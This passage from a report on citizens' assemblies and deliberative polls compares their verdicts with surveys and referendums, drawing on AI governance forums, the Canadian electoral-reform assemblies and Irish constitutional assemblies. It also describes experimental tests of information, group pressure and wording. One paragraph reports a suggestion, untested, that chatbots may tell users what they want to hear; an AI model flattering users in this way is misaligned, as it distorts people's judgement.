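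On AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and technology firms. The American participants in the wearables forum gave a similar answer about glasses at work and in school, with 36% wanting governments to decide and 34% wanting companies to. But 80% of the participants wanted the workplace or school to decide, an option that Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer. Comparing only the two options common to both studies would therefore show a close match but leave out the option most participants wanted.

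The two studies seem to disagree about India. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant preference there between governments and firms, while the wearables participants were much more favourable to government decisions about glasses in public (72%) than to company decisions (51%). Participants already preferred government decisions before deliberating, by 64% to 51%, so deliberation explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from who took part, or from how filming in public differs from the uses of AI in the survey.

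### Direction and detail

Matching the public on a broad principle is an easy test for a mini-public. If 90% of the public wants AI systems to identify themselves, a badly skewed group could still support this by a large majority. Trade-offs are a harder test because opinion is more evenly divided, so a modest skew can change which side wins. Governments and companies also need more help with trade-offs, since they rarely need to find out whether people like transparency.

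The table compares participants' answers after deliberation with those from the closest survey. No pair used identical questions, and some pairs compare people in different countries, so any match is approximate.

| | Participants after deliberating | People who did not deliberate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad direction** | | | |
| Disclosure | Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent | 90% in the 2025 Swiss survey wanted AI systems to identify themselves | Match |
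| Oversight | 65% of Americans in the wearables forum opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public | 79% of Americans in the Program for Public Consultation's survey favoured testing high-stakes AI before use | Match, on different products |
| Protecting workers | Swiss assembly: tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and fund retraining | Large majorities of Californians supported protection for workers at risk of displacement | Match on the aim; the survey result doesn't cover the tax |
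| **Specific trade-offs** | | | |
| Governments or companies, at work | United States: 36% for governments, 34% for companies, 80% for the workplace or school | Lundgren and Tallberg: no clear preference across seven countries | Match on two options; the survey left out the most popular one |
| Governments or companies, in India | 72% for governments, 51% for companies, on AI glasses in public | Lundgren and Tallberg: no significant preference | No match |
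| Convenience or control over recording | 73% of Americans opposed glasses that decide for themselves when to record | The American report gives no final answers from the comparison group | Unknown |

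## Checking assemblies against referendums and polls on other subjects

Governments in British Columbia, Ontario and Ireland have put assemblies' proposals to referendums. Researchers can then compare the members' views with the votes of millions of people, who all answer the same question about a specific proposal. But most of those voters haven't studied the subject as the members have.

### Two provinces look for a new electoral system

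British Columbia's elections used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat. In 1996 the party with the most votes lost the election, and in 2001 the winning party's opponents together took 42% of the vote but only two of the 79 seats. After these results, the government set up an assembly in 2003 to study alternatives to this system and promised a referendum on any change the assembly recommended.

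*Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, describes the assembly's recruitment and votes. Staff sent 23,034 letters and received 1,715 positive replies (7.4%). They drew one man and one woman from each district by lot, then added two First Nations members because the first draw had produced none. The 160 members worked for eleven months and held 50 public hearings.

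The members eventually compared two replacements for first past the post. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, and any vote a candidate doesn't need passes to the voter's next choice. Under mixed member proportional (MMP), people vote for a local candidate and a party, and extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. The members preferred STV to MMP by 123 to 31. They then rejected first past the post by 142 to 11 and voted 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the public.

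Ontario followed in 2006 with a similar assembly of 103 people. The electoral office wrote to more than 120,000 residents, and 7,033 of them (under 6%) were willing to be considered (Rose 2007, *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*). Rose, the assembly's academic director, suspects that the invitation appealed more to people who already wanted reform, since those content with the existing system had little reason to spend months discussing its replacement. The members voted 75 to 25 for MMP over STV, and then 86 to 16 for MMP over first past the post (Stephenson and Tanguay 2009, *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*).

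The British Columbia and Ontario assemblies used similar methods and both wanted to drop first past the post, but they chose different systems to replace it. The provinces had different publics and politics, so this is only a rough test of whether a second assembly would repeat the first one's verdict. Still, anyone who had concluded from the British Columbian report that informed Canadians prefer STV would have been wrong about Ontario's assembly. As in the comparisons on AI, the general direction was easier to predict than the details.

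### The results side by side

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from December 2012 to February 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. After one weekend discussing same-sex marriage, 79% of the Convention's members voted for it and 19% against (Citizens' Assembly, 2023).

The table compares that vote and the Canadian ones with the referendums that followed. The referendum results for British Columbia come from Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010), and those for Ontario come from Stephenson and Tanguay. The Referendum Commission's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015* gives 1,201,607 votes for same-sex marriage and 734,300 against, or 62.1% in favour. The assembly percentages leave out members who gave no opinion, because the referendum percentages count only votes for one side or the other.

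| Proposal and year of the referendum | Assembly | Referendum | Gap in points | Majorities on the same side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, STV, 2005 | 95.4% | 57.7% | 37.7 | Yes |
| British Columbia, STV, 2009 | 95.4% | 39.1% | 56.3 | No |
| Ontario, MMP, 2007 | 84.3% | 36.9% | 47.4 | No |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage, 2015 | 80.6% | 62.1% | 18.5 | Yes |

The assembly was more favourable than the electorate in all four cases, and by more than chance in selecting its members could plausibly explain. The majority of the assembly agreed with the majority of voters in only two of the cases.

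Ontario's gap depends on which assembly vote one uses. The 86 to 16 vote was a choice between the old system and the new one, like the question on the public's ballot. The next day, members voted 94 to 8 to recommend MMP, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *38th Parliament, 2nd Session* (2007). Some members who preferred first past the post must have been willing to let the province decide. Using the second vote would widen the gap to 55.3 points, but part of the increase would come from members who supported the recommendation as a courtesy to their colleagues, much as Belgians who disagreed with a message could vote to include it in their panel's report.

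The Irish Convention also included politicians, whose votes might account for much of the 79% support for same-sex marriage. If all 100 members voted, at least 45 of the 66 citizens (68%) must have supported it, even if every politician and the chair did too. Support among the citizens could therefore have been anywhere from slightly to far above the public's 62%.

### When the question changes on the way to the ballot

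On several other Irish subjects, the government asked voters a different question from the one the members had answered. A gap in percentage points would then reflect differences in both opinion and wording, but a comparison can still show whether the majorities took the same side.

The Convention supported a lower minimum age for presidential candidates by 50% to 47%. The question was an extra item on a ballot about the length of the president's term, and it didn't name a new age. The government proposed lowering the limit from 35 to 21, and voters rejected this on the day they approved same-sex marriage. Convention members who had a limit of 30 in mind might also have rejected 21. The margin was only three points and 34 members weren't ordinary citizens, so most of the citizen members may have opposed any reduction.

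On blasphemy, 61% of the Convention's members voted against keeping the constitutional offence as it was. When asked what should happen if it changed, 53% wanted to replace it with a general provision that included incitement to religious hatred, and only 38% wanted to remove it altogether. In October 2018 the government asked voters to remove it, and they agreed. The public and the Convention had both favoured change, but voters approved the less popular of the Convention's two options. (Members who wanted no change at all could answer the second question too, and they may have chosen replacement as the lesser evil. Removal could still have been the favourite among members who wanted change.)

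The Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, which protected the life of the unborn, and recommended replacing it so that parliament could legislate on abortion. Voters agreed in May 2018. This was a closer match, although a parliamentary committee had considered the assembly's report before the vote.

The care amendment put to Irish voters in March 2024 differed from what the Convention and a later citizens' assembly had recommended. The constitution said that the state should "endeavour to ensure" that mothers did not have to neglect their duties in the home for paid work. The Convention voted by 88% to 11% to change this clause, and 98% wanted it to cover all carers in the home. Members also rated how strong the state's duty should be on a five-point scale. The two weakest levels, the lowest being "endeavour to support", were chosen by 24%. Another 35% chose "a reasonable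 level of support", and 42% chose something stronger. The later citizens' assembly, on gender equality, also wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead proposed that the state would "strive" to support it, and voters rejected the amendment.

Voters also rejected an amendment on the definition of the family that day, and the government had written that wording too. The defeats therefore don't show whether the public agreed with the assemblies, and a stronger duty might have lost by more.

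A majority of voters sided with the assembly in four of the nine votes: the 2005 vote in British Columbia and the Irish votes on marriage, abortion and blasphemy. Leaving out the two amendments of 2024 makes it four out of seven. The two scores differ only because they use different rules for which referendums count.

### Why the score is not a hit rate

Voters get to judge only the assembly proposals that a government puts to a referendum, so the results don't show how often voters would approve an assembly's proposals overall. The Irish Convention made 38 recommendations, 18 of which needed a change to the constitution. By the end of 2018, voters had approved two of these 18 and rejected one. If all 18 had gone to a vote, voters could have approved anywhere from two to 17.

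Governments don't always hold referendums on the most popular proposals. In the ballot that split 50% to 47% on the age of presidential candidates, 94% supported giving citizens a say in who could stand. The government held a referendum on the age proposal but not on the other.

In France, the Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot and delivered its proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron rejected three of them almost immediately, including a lower speed limit on motorways, which most people opposed in polls at the time. He promised a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution but dropped the plan the following year, so French voters never voted on any of the proposals. Polls can cover every proposal, including those a government has shelved, but poll respondents may be hearing of a measure for the first time, while referendum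 voters have had a campaign to think about it.

Governments also hold these referendums only when an assembly wants change. The Irish Convention voted by 57% to 43% against shortening the president's term and by 79% to 20% against replacing Ireland's version of STV with MMP, and the public did not vote on either proposal. If voters would have supported a shorter term, the assembly was less favourable to change than the public, but the referendum results would not show it. This selection partly explains why support for the winning proposals was consistently higher in the assemblies than among the public.

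British Columbia is the clearest example of why these results should not be read as a test of accuracy. The assembly voted once, in 2004, and the public voted on its proposal twice, in 2005 and 2009. Support fell by 18.6 points between the two referendums, so no single forecast could have been right both times. By 2009, the elections of 1996 and 2001 were further in the past, each side now had 500,000 dollars of public money for its campaign, and voters could see maps of the proposed districts. The government had said that voters were short of information in 2005 because they had no maps. If ignorance had been the only thing holding support down, the extra information should have raised it.

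The ballot had changed too. In 2005 voters answered yes or no to STV "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", while in 2009 they chose between the existing system and the assembly's proposal, each described on the ballot. Ontario had used the same layout in 2007, and reformers there complained that the wording made their task harder. Support was 58% in the yes-or-no vote and below 40% in both votes between two named systems, but three referendums are too few to show that the layout caused the difference.

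Ontario's campaign was so quiet that many voters may have heard little of the assembly's case. Stephenson and Tanguay describe the referendum as almost an afterthought to the election held on the same day. British Columbia had mailed its assembly's report to every household, but people in Ontario had to ask for a copy. The reformers raised just over $500,000. A few weeks before the vote, the chair of the main group against the proposal said he had spent $500 of his own money on printed material. Voters who know little about a proposal may prefer to keep the system they have, even if nobody spends much to persuade them.

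Approval thresholds also complicate the scoring. Both Canadian governments required a yes vote of 60% across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports that STV won a majority in 77 of British Columbia's 79 districts, but it fell 2.3 points short of the province-wide threshold. An Irish constitutional amendment would have passed with that result, because it needs only a simple majority. Whether the 2005 vote counts as a success for the assembly therefore depends on whether one counts majorities or laws passed.

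A referendum result covers only the people who voted. Turnout in the Irish marriage referendum was 60.5%, so the 62.1% in favour amounted to about 37% of the electorate. An assembly that tries to represent all adults, including those who seldom vote, might differ from the voters and still reflect the public's views.

### Did voters follow the assembly?

A proposal may do well because voters have thought about it and like it, or because they trust the people who wrote it. Research on the 2005 vote in British Columbia found evidence of such trust. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French 2012) describes a study in which Fred Cutler and colleagues divided STV supporters into two groups. The larger group, whom they called populists, didn't need to know much about STV, but did need to know that the assembly's members were ordinary people from all walks of life who had deliberated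 fairly and largely agreed. The smaller group wanted to be sure that the members understood the subject.

Cutler and colleagues thought that voters might come to rely on assemblies' judgement without studying the proposals themselves, which is close to MacKenzie and Warren's idea of a trusted proxy. An assembly could influence a referendum this way, but it would depend on voters knowing that the assembly exists and what sort of people were in it, and Ontario did much less to tell them.

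The later referendums made some of the same researchers more cautious. *When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and colleagues, covers both Canadian assemblies and all three votes. French points out that the book no longer predicts that voters will leave the details to a trusted assembly. The book recommends assemblies only where most people already agree that there is a real problem and that the political system has failed to solve it. It also proposes that members stay together after their final vote to argue for their recommendation in public.

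That advice fits the difference between the provinces. In British Columbia, the elections of 1996 and 2001 had recently shown how lopsided first-past-the-post results could be. In Ontario, Stephenson and Tanguay surveyed a thousand people just after the referendum, and 67% said they didn't trust government, but 74% were satisfied with the way democracy worked in the province. Most people apparently didn't think the problem the assembly had spent eight months trying to solve was serious.

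The members could easily have missed this. Almost 90% of the more than a thousand written submissions they received from the public favoured changing the electoral system, but a few months later 63% of voters chose to keep it. The submissions were no check on whether the assembly was close to public opinion, because the people who wrote them had volunteered, just as the members had.

The share of members who could answer at least three out of four factual questions about electoral systems also rose from 9% before the learning phase to 81% afterwards. Most voters had nothing like this training. But without matching answers from before the assembly met, nobody can say how much of the 47-point gap came from learning.

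French sees a problem in sending a well-studied proposal back to people who haven't studied it. If ordinary citizens need months of expert teaching to reach a sound judgement, he asks, why let an electorate without that teaching overrule them? Lafont would answer that the electorate has to live under the result. The more an assembly's verdict depends on what its members learned, the worse it will predict a vote by people who haven't learned it.

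### Which lessons apply to AI

The minister would be wrong to correct her assembly's 70% by subtracting the gaps seen elsewhere. Subtracting the smallest gap in the table leaves 51.5% support for the hiring rule, enough for it to pass a referendum, while subtracting the largest leaves 13.7%, and the rule would be heavily defeated.

She can learn more from the subjects of the votes. The gap was smallest on same-sex marriage, which people could form a view on without a course of lectures, and much larger on electoral systems. Rose thinks the Ontario assembly worked well partly because its members arrived without firm positions on the subject, and he says nobody knew how an assembly would handle entrenched ones. With only four votes in two countries, the pattern could have other causes, including the Irish politicians. But it suggests some caution about technical proposals on AI. A new independent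 audit body, such as the one the Swiss assembly proposed, is more like MMP than same-sex marriage, because few people have an opinion about it until somebody explains what it would do.

An invitation to discuss AI may also appeal more to people who want new rules, as Rose suspects happened with electoral reform. A government, or a company that sponsors a forum, can reword an AI proposal before acting on it, as Ireland's government did with the proposal on care.

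Other features of the Canadian cases are less relevant to AI. In Ontario, a vote against MMP was a vote for a system people had used all their lives. New uses of AI often have no such familiar rule, so people may be more willing to risk a change. Fournier and colleagues' condition also seems easier to meet, at least for some uses. Large majorities wanted strict regulation in the Swiss survey and compulsory tests for high-stakes AI in the University of Maryland's, while reformers in Ontario had no comparable public demand. But opponents of a rule on AI could include companies with a lot of money at stake, which would probably spend more than the 500 dollars that went on leaflets in Canada.

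A delay between an assembly's recommendation and a public vote would matter more for AI than it did for electoral reform. British Columbia's voters could consider in 2009 the same system that the assembly had recommended in 2004, because the single transferable vote had not changed. A rule for AI in hiring might describe products that no longer exist by the time of a vote four and a half years later. If the public then rejected the rule, a minister would have to find out whether people disagreed with the assembly or thought its rule was out of date.

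## Finding out why participants and public differ

Suppose the minister learns from a comparison group that 10 of the 25 points in her gap come from volunteer bias and the other 15 arose during the assembly. She still doesn't know what produced those 15.

A forecast of public opinion depends on why the assembly's members and the public differ. If the members learned facts that most people lack, the public might move the same way after learning them. If they gave in to the most confident speakers, there is no reason to expect the public to follow. Some of the gap may come from what each group was asked rather than from a difference of opinion, since the assembly voted on a text it had negotiated and the pollster asked a one-line question.

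### Reading, listening and talking

Organisers usually attribute the difference between participants and the public to new information. If they are right, participants' opinions should change most on subjects they knew little about, and people who receive the same information without attending should shift in the same direction.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tested part of this at a 2002 Deliberative Poll in the New Haven region of Connecticut. The 133 participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether to share property tax revenue from new commercial developments. The region's most popular daily newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. All participants received briefing materials on both issues beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned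 small groups to discuss either the airport or revenue sharing first, and surveyed everyone after that session. At that point, some participants had had the chance to read about revenue sharing but hadn't yet discussed it.

J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the results in *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. People who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions of it dramatically. Those who had discussed only the airport did not change their opinions of revenue sharing, so the invitation and briefing materials apparently had little effect by themselves. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments.

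In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) seem to have found that members of an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue changed their attitudes more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They conclude that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Australian information phase was part of the jury's proceedings, whereas New Haven participants got their briefing materials in advance and may not have read them closely. The New Haven sessions also combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so we can't tell which changed people's minds. Both results would make sense if people change their minds mostly when they pay attention to the evidence, whether or not they discuss it afterwards.

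Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, separated talking from private study more cleanly. They point out that Goodin and Niemeyer had no control group. In their own experiment, run in 2017 with the help of two US senators, 402 of the senators' constituents considered immigration reform under one of three conditions:

- 198 people discussed it in small groups by text chat for 45 minutes to an hour, with a moderator and short videos.
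- 102 people went through the same videos and the same trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush.
- 102 people, the control group, had access to the same material but could skip it.

The researchers then asked 41 questions about satisfaction with the session, knowledge, emotions, trust and whether people felt they had changed their minds. On average, private study raised scores by 3.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and discussion raised them by 5.8. Discussion also had the larger effect on people's sense of having changed their minds (9 points against 5). It seems to do more than pass on facts, because it did no better than private study on the factual quiz. Private study raised quiz scores by 7 points and discussion by 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

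The experiment can't show whether talking widens the gap with the public, because the researchers asked people whether their minds had changed but not in which direction. The chat groups also met at fixed times, which suited some people better than others. Minozzi and colleagues had to use weights to correct for differences they found between the groups.

The New Haven result suggests that members of an assembly on AI will change their views more on little-known matters, such as who should audit a recruitment system, than on job losses, which people often read about. Two issues in one region are weak evidence for this, although J-PAL notes that other Deliberative Polls have found the same pattern.

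To test the effect of information, the minister could give a random half of a public survey sample the assembly's briefing and recordings of its experts, then ask everyone about the hiring rule. If support is 60% in the informed half and 45% in the other, information alone could account for the 15 points. If it is 45% in both, something else at the assembly probably changed the members' minds. The University of Maryland's survey on testing AI systems came close to this design, but all its respondents read the arguments, so it had no uninformed group for comparison.

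### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A chatbot can supply facts and arguments without other citizens taking part. In the March 2026 experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people rated proposals before and after discussing them with a chatbot for an average of ten minutes. The 65 proposals came from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the Meta forum.

The changes tended to match those at the original Deliberative Polls, both on the Meta forum's questions about chatbots and on questions about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. People who had talked to the chatbot about travel instead showed no sign of such a match, so the match probably didn't come from answering the questions twice or from using a chatbot.

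People who talked privately to a machine tended to shift their views in the same direction as Deliberative Poll participants, even though they had no group to please. This makes group pressure a less likely explanation for the direction of the participants' shift.

Information may not have been the cause, because a chatbot can also change someone's mind with well-phrased arguments or by encouraging a view she already leans towards, and the experiment didn't separate these effects. Chatbots are also trained on large amounts of published text, which probably includes much of what experts draw on when they write briefing materials. If so, both sets of participants may have heard similar arguments, and a different selection might have changed both groups' views in another direction.

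At the Deliberative Polls, the average distance between Democrats' and Republicans' views shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. Perhaps people move towards the other party only when they meet its supporters. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

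They also use Deliberative Polls as their standard for good influence, so their result can't be evidence that the polls move people towards better opinions.

### Group pressure

People in a discussion tend to seek approval and avoid disagreement, and some are listened to more than others. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues reason that if such pressures dominate, the opinions of a small group's members should become more alike after discussion. The group's average opinion should also move further in the direction it already leaned, which is called group polarisation, and towards the initial opinions of men, the better educated and the better off, which the researchers call domination.

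They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. If A1 is a group's average before deliberation and A2 its average afterwards, polarisation is

(A2 − A1) × S

where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. The result is positive when the group has become more extreme and negative when it has moved the other way. If group pressure were the main force, most groups should have positive scores on all the measures. If people mainly weighed the arguments, groups should become more extreme in about half of cases and less extreme in the other half, because good arguments can pull either way.

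The published version of *Deliberative Distortions?* uses data from 372 small groups at 21 Deliberative Polls, with 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| Effect | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions became more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, by type of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These effects are tiny. If five people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle, the group would score −0.025 for polarisation, which is slightly more movement than the study found on average. Minozzi and colleagues also found little evidence that discussion was less valuable to women, non-white participants or people without a degree, although their sample was too small to rule out modest differences.

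Fishkin helped to test his own format, but a more important limit is that the test covered only Deliberative Polls, where participants answer an anonymous questionnaire and never have to agree on anything. Members of an assembly have to agree on a text, often after weeks together, and a member who objects may feel she is spoiling other people's work. The averages in the table also combine many issues, so they don't rule out strong group pressure on a few of them.

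The minister could check for group pressure in her own assembly by asking members to answer the poll's question anonymously on the day of the final vote. If 70 voted for the hiring rule but only 58 supported it anonymously, up to 12 of the votes may have been due to group pressure.

### Who chooses the arguments

Members can weigh only the arguments they hear or come up with themselves. Cherry, Capstick and colleagues (2021), in *Citizens' Climate Assemblies*, studied how organisers' choices affected Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people for committees of the British parliament. The researchers observed the sessions, interviewed members and organisers, and compared the experts' slides with the final report.

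Some of the opinions that the report attributed to members came straight from the slides. One expert slide listed "additional employment opportunities" as an advantage of making products more efficiently, and the report used the same words to describe what members felt. Members may well have agreed with the points they repeated. But policy experts' lists of pros and cons tend to leave out everyday concerns, such as whether a busy person has time to take a broken toaster to a repair café. An opinion poll might pick up such concerns, and the assembly would then appear more supportive than the public because nobody at the assembly had raised them.

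The assembly's main question mattered too. Members had to consider how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament had already decided that it should, which was partly why the organisers chose this question. An assembly on how employers should use AI in hiring would likewise reveal little about whether people want employers to use it at all.

Experts' phrases in the recommendations, or a jump in opinion just after one speaker, may be signs that the selection of experts influenced the result. Neither proves that the selection was unfair, since a speaker may persuade people because she is right. A stronger test is to divide the members at random between two groups of experts that the organisers consider balanced, and see whether both halves reach the same verdict. The Belgian panel changed its experts for everyone at once, so we can't tell from its results what difference the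 change made.

### What was on the menu

Climate Assembly UK recommended taxing flights, but its members could not choose a future without such a tax. The organisers offered a carbon tax on all flights and two taxes that would rise as people flew more. Of the 36 members who considered air travel, 29 supported the most popular of the three. If a pollster asked the public whether it wanted a tax on flying at all, that would be a different question from the one those members answered.

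The same 36 people chose among five futures for the number of air passengers, four of which involved growth. The futures with 25% and 50% more passengers did best, and the assembly recommended growth of 25–50% by 2050. But the future with 25% more passengers got eight first-choice votes, and the one with 15% fewer got seven. Cherry and colleagues point out that a single changed vote could have led to a very different recommendation.

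On most policies, members could agree with as many options as they liked. Experts had written 100 of these options and members added 39. More than 80 of the experts' options and all 39 of the members' won majority support. The members may have liked nearly everything, or some of the agreement may be due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed. If a pollster offered the public the same long list in the same way, acquiescence alone might make the results match.

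Members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate helped to write the measures instead of mainly judging options prepared for them. Legal experts could help with drafting, which Cherry and colleagues think partly explains why the convention recommended a law against ecocide. The British and French publics differ, so comparing the British and French cases can't isolate the effect of the method. But the comparison supports Cherry and colleagues' conclusion that "no method is able simply to reflect the underlying wishes of citizens".

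For the hiring rule, the organisers could randomly assign half the members to choose among three versions of human review, and give the other half the same three options plus "no new rule". If support for human review is much lower in the second group, leaving out that option accounted for some of the 70% support. The poll should then offer the public the same choices.

### A negotiated text and a one-line question

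A mini-public's recommendation usually contains conditions that members added to win each other over, and a poll on "restricting AI in hiring" would leave those conditions out. Some people who oppose restrictions in general might accept a rule that only requires a person to look at the applicant's file. The resulting gap between participants and public would come from the difference in wording.

Research on explainable AI illustrates why the form of a question matters. An AI system's decisions are explainable if people can understand how it reaches them. People asked only about explainability can say they want it without giving anything up. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers told survey participants that a more accurate system is often less explainable, and had them set a balance between the two on a slider. Participants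 valued explanations but put accuracy first. A poll that asked only about explainability would not have shown that priority. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) put the same trade-off to two citizens' juries, so the slider survey is a fairer comparison for their jurors than a poll on whether people like explanations.

A researcher can measure the effect of wording by asking assembly members the poll's question in addition to recording their vote. Suppose 70% of members support the full text of the hiring rule, but 52% support "restricting AI in hiring", compared with 45% of the public. Then 18 points of the 25-point gap come from the wording, and 7 come from a difference between members and the public on the same question. Showing the full text to a random half of the poll's respondents would reveal whether the rule's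 conditions affect the public's support in the same way.

### Running the assembly again

The causes described so far can combine differently each time a group meets. For example, an early speaker may tell a moving story that others take up, and the discussion never returns to the drawbacks. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, cite earlier research suggesting that early exchanges could shape the rest of a discussion in this way and lead the same jury to different judgments on similar cases. They devised an online test that changes the pseudonyms participants see, so that the same jury can meet again without its members realizing it.

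Members of a full assembly can't forget their first meeting, so the equivalent test is to convene a second assembly from the same public, on the same question and at the same time. The existing repeats are weaker tests. *Experts and evidence (2020)* examines three Scottish citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, but the juries met in different places, whose residents may have had different opinions from the start. The assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario, which agreed on the direction of reform but not on the details, also came from different publics.

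Cherry and colleagues found a similar pattern across climate assemblies, including 15 local ones in Britain. The local assemblies used different questions and methods, but their members consistently called for more public engagement and education. Across local and national assemblies, support was highest for measures with a visible effect on daily life, such as better public transport and home heating. This is some evidence that different assemblies give broadly similar advice, but weaker evidence that they agree on detail, because many of the local recommendations were too vague to contradict one another.

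Repeats also need enough people. If two assemblies of 100 were random samples of an evenly divided public, they could differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. For two citizens' juries of 34, the average size in the OECD's figures, the margin is about 24 points, so any agreement between them may also be due to chance.

Deliberative Polls already contain a cheaper version of the test, because organisers assign participants to small groups at random. Suppose opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.8 after deliberation, and each group has 15 people, about the average in the data of Luskin and colleagues. If the groups' discussions made no difference, the standard deviation of their final averages would be about

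2.8 / √15 = 0.72

and nearly all the averages would fall within 1.4 points of the overall average. A much wider spread would mean that the result depended on which group a person happened to join. All the groups share the same briefing and experts, though, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about what a differently briefed assembly would conclude.

### How long a result lasts

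An assembly's verdict can go out of date because its members change their minds again, because the public does, or because the subject changes.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* follows participants in America in One Room, the 2019 Deliberative Poll, and a comparison group for about a year. The participants still differed significantly from the comparison group in their voting intentions and actual voting behaviour, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. Participants' opinions on policy could still return to what they were before, even if their interest in politics lasts. Greater engagement may also keep participants unlike the public if they continue to follow the news more closely than other people do.

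The minister would have to survey the members and the comparison group again a year later to find out whether the members' opinions on the hiring rule last. If the 15-point effect had shrunk to 5, she should be wary of planning around it. She might also ask members who had changed back why they did, to distinguish those who had read new evidence from those who had forgotten the old evidence.

Public opinion on AI changed while researchers were still publishing their results. Kris Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that Americans' anxiety about AI has intensified since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that nearly eight in ten now think government regulation is urgent. Rose worked on Meta's forums and is arguing for more of them, and he doesn't cite a survey repeated over time that would show how much opinion changed. But the Stanford figures also suggest that Americans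 have become more negative about AI, since American participants in the 2025 wearables forum started out less positive about it than those in the 2023 Meta forum.

Those two forums also provide a test of how to use an old result to predict a new one. In 2023, the share of participants who saw a positive impact from AI on their lives rose 4.6 points during deliberation, to 54.4%. In 2025, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. Using the final 2023 figure to predict the final 2025 figure would have given a result 7.2 points too high. Adding the 2023 rise to the 2025 starting figure gives 42.8%, which is closer but still 4.4 points too low. One pair of forums can't establish a rule, but it seems sensible to start from current opinion and treat the old effect of deliberation as a rough guide.

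Sometimes the proposal that participants considered no longer exists. Participants in the National Deliberation on AI Policies discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025, but Rose mentions that the state had repealed and replaced it by June 2026. A poll on the new law would not test their verdict on the old one. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their experiment because the relevant facts had changed since the last Deliberative Poll on it. They expect many of the questions they did use, especially those on AI, to need fresh data soon.

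### Matching causes to tests

| Cause | Sign in the data | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Opinions move most on unfamiliar subjects | Give a random half of a public survey the assembly's briefing and expert evidence |
| Discussion and group pressure | Small groups with the same briefing end further apart than chance allows, or open votes are more one-sided than private answers | Compare random discussion groups with people who study the same material alone, and collect anonymous answers |
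| Choice of briefing and experts | Recommendations repeat experts' wording, or opinion jumps after one speaker | Assign members at random to different balanced panels of experts |
| Options offered | All the options share a feature, or nearly every option passes | Give a random half of the members a wider choice, and offer the public the same lists |
| Question form | Members answer the poll's question differently from how they voted | Put both the full text and the one-line question to members and public |
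| Passage of time | Newer polls differ from those taken when the assembly met, or members' opinions drift back | Survey members, comparison group and public again with the same questions |

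## Testing how the public responds to an assembly's verdict

The minister's announcement that 70% of the assembly voted for the hiring rule could raise public support above 45%, or it could leave support unchanged but make opponents more willing to accept the rule. Researchers study both responses by giving randomly assigned groups different information about a mini-public and comparing their answers.

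### Changing what people want

Evidence is mixed on whether a verdict alone changes people's opinions. Two survey experiments by Boulianne suggest that some people revise their view of a policy after hearing what a mini-public recommended, but Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, found no such effect in Ireland. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the country should introduce a basic income of 200 euros a week for every adult, which would replace most other benefits and require higher taxes. Respondents then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided the matter. One third read that a citizens' assembly had recommended what they wanted, another third that it had recommended the opposite, and the rest that there had been no assembly.

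People in all the groups were equally likely to change their opinion, whereas a persuasive verdict should have led those whose view the assembly rejected to change sides more often than the others. That doesn't rule out persuasion, since 34% of those who read about an assembly couldn't correctly recall its recommendation afterwards. Every respondent also read that the final decision had gone against them, which could have led some people in each group to reconsider. But the account gave the assembly's recommendation without its arguments, so changing sides because of it would have been the blind deference that worries Lafont, and there was no sign of that here.

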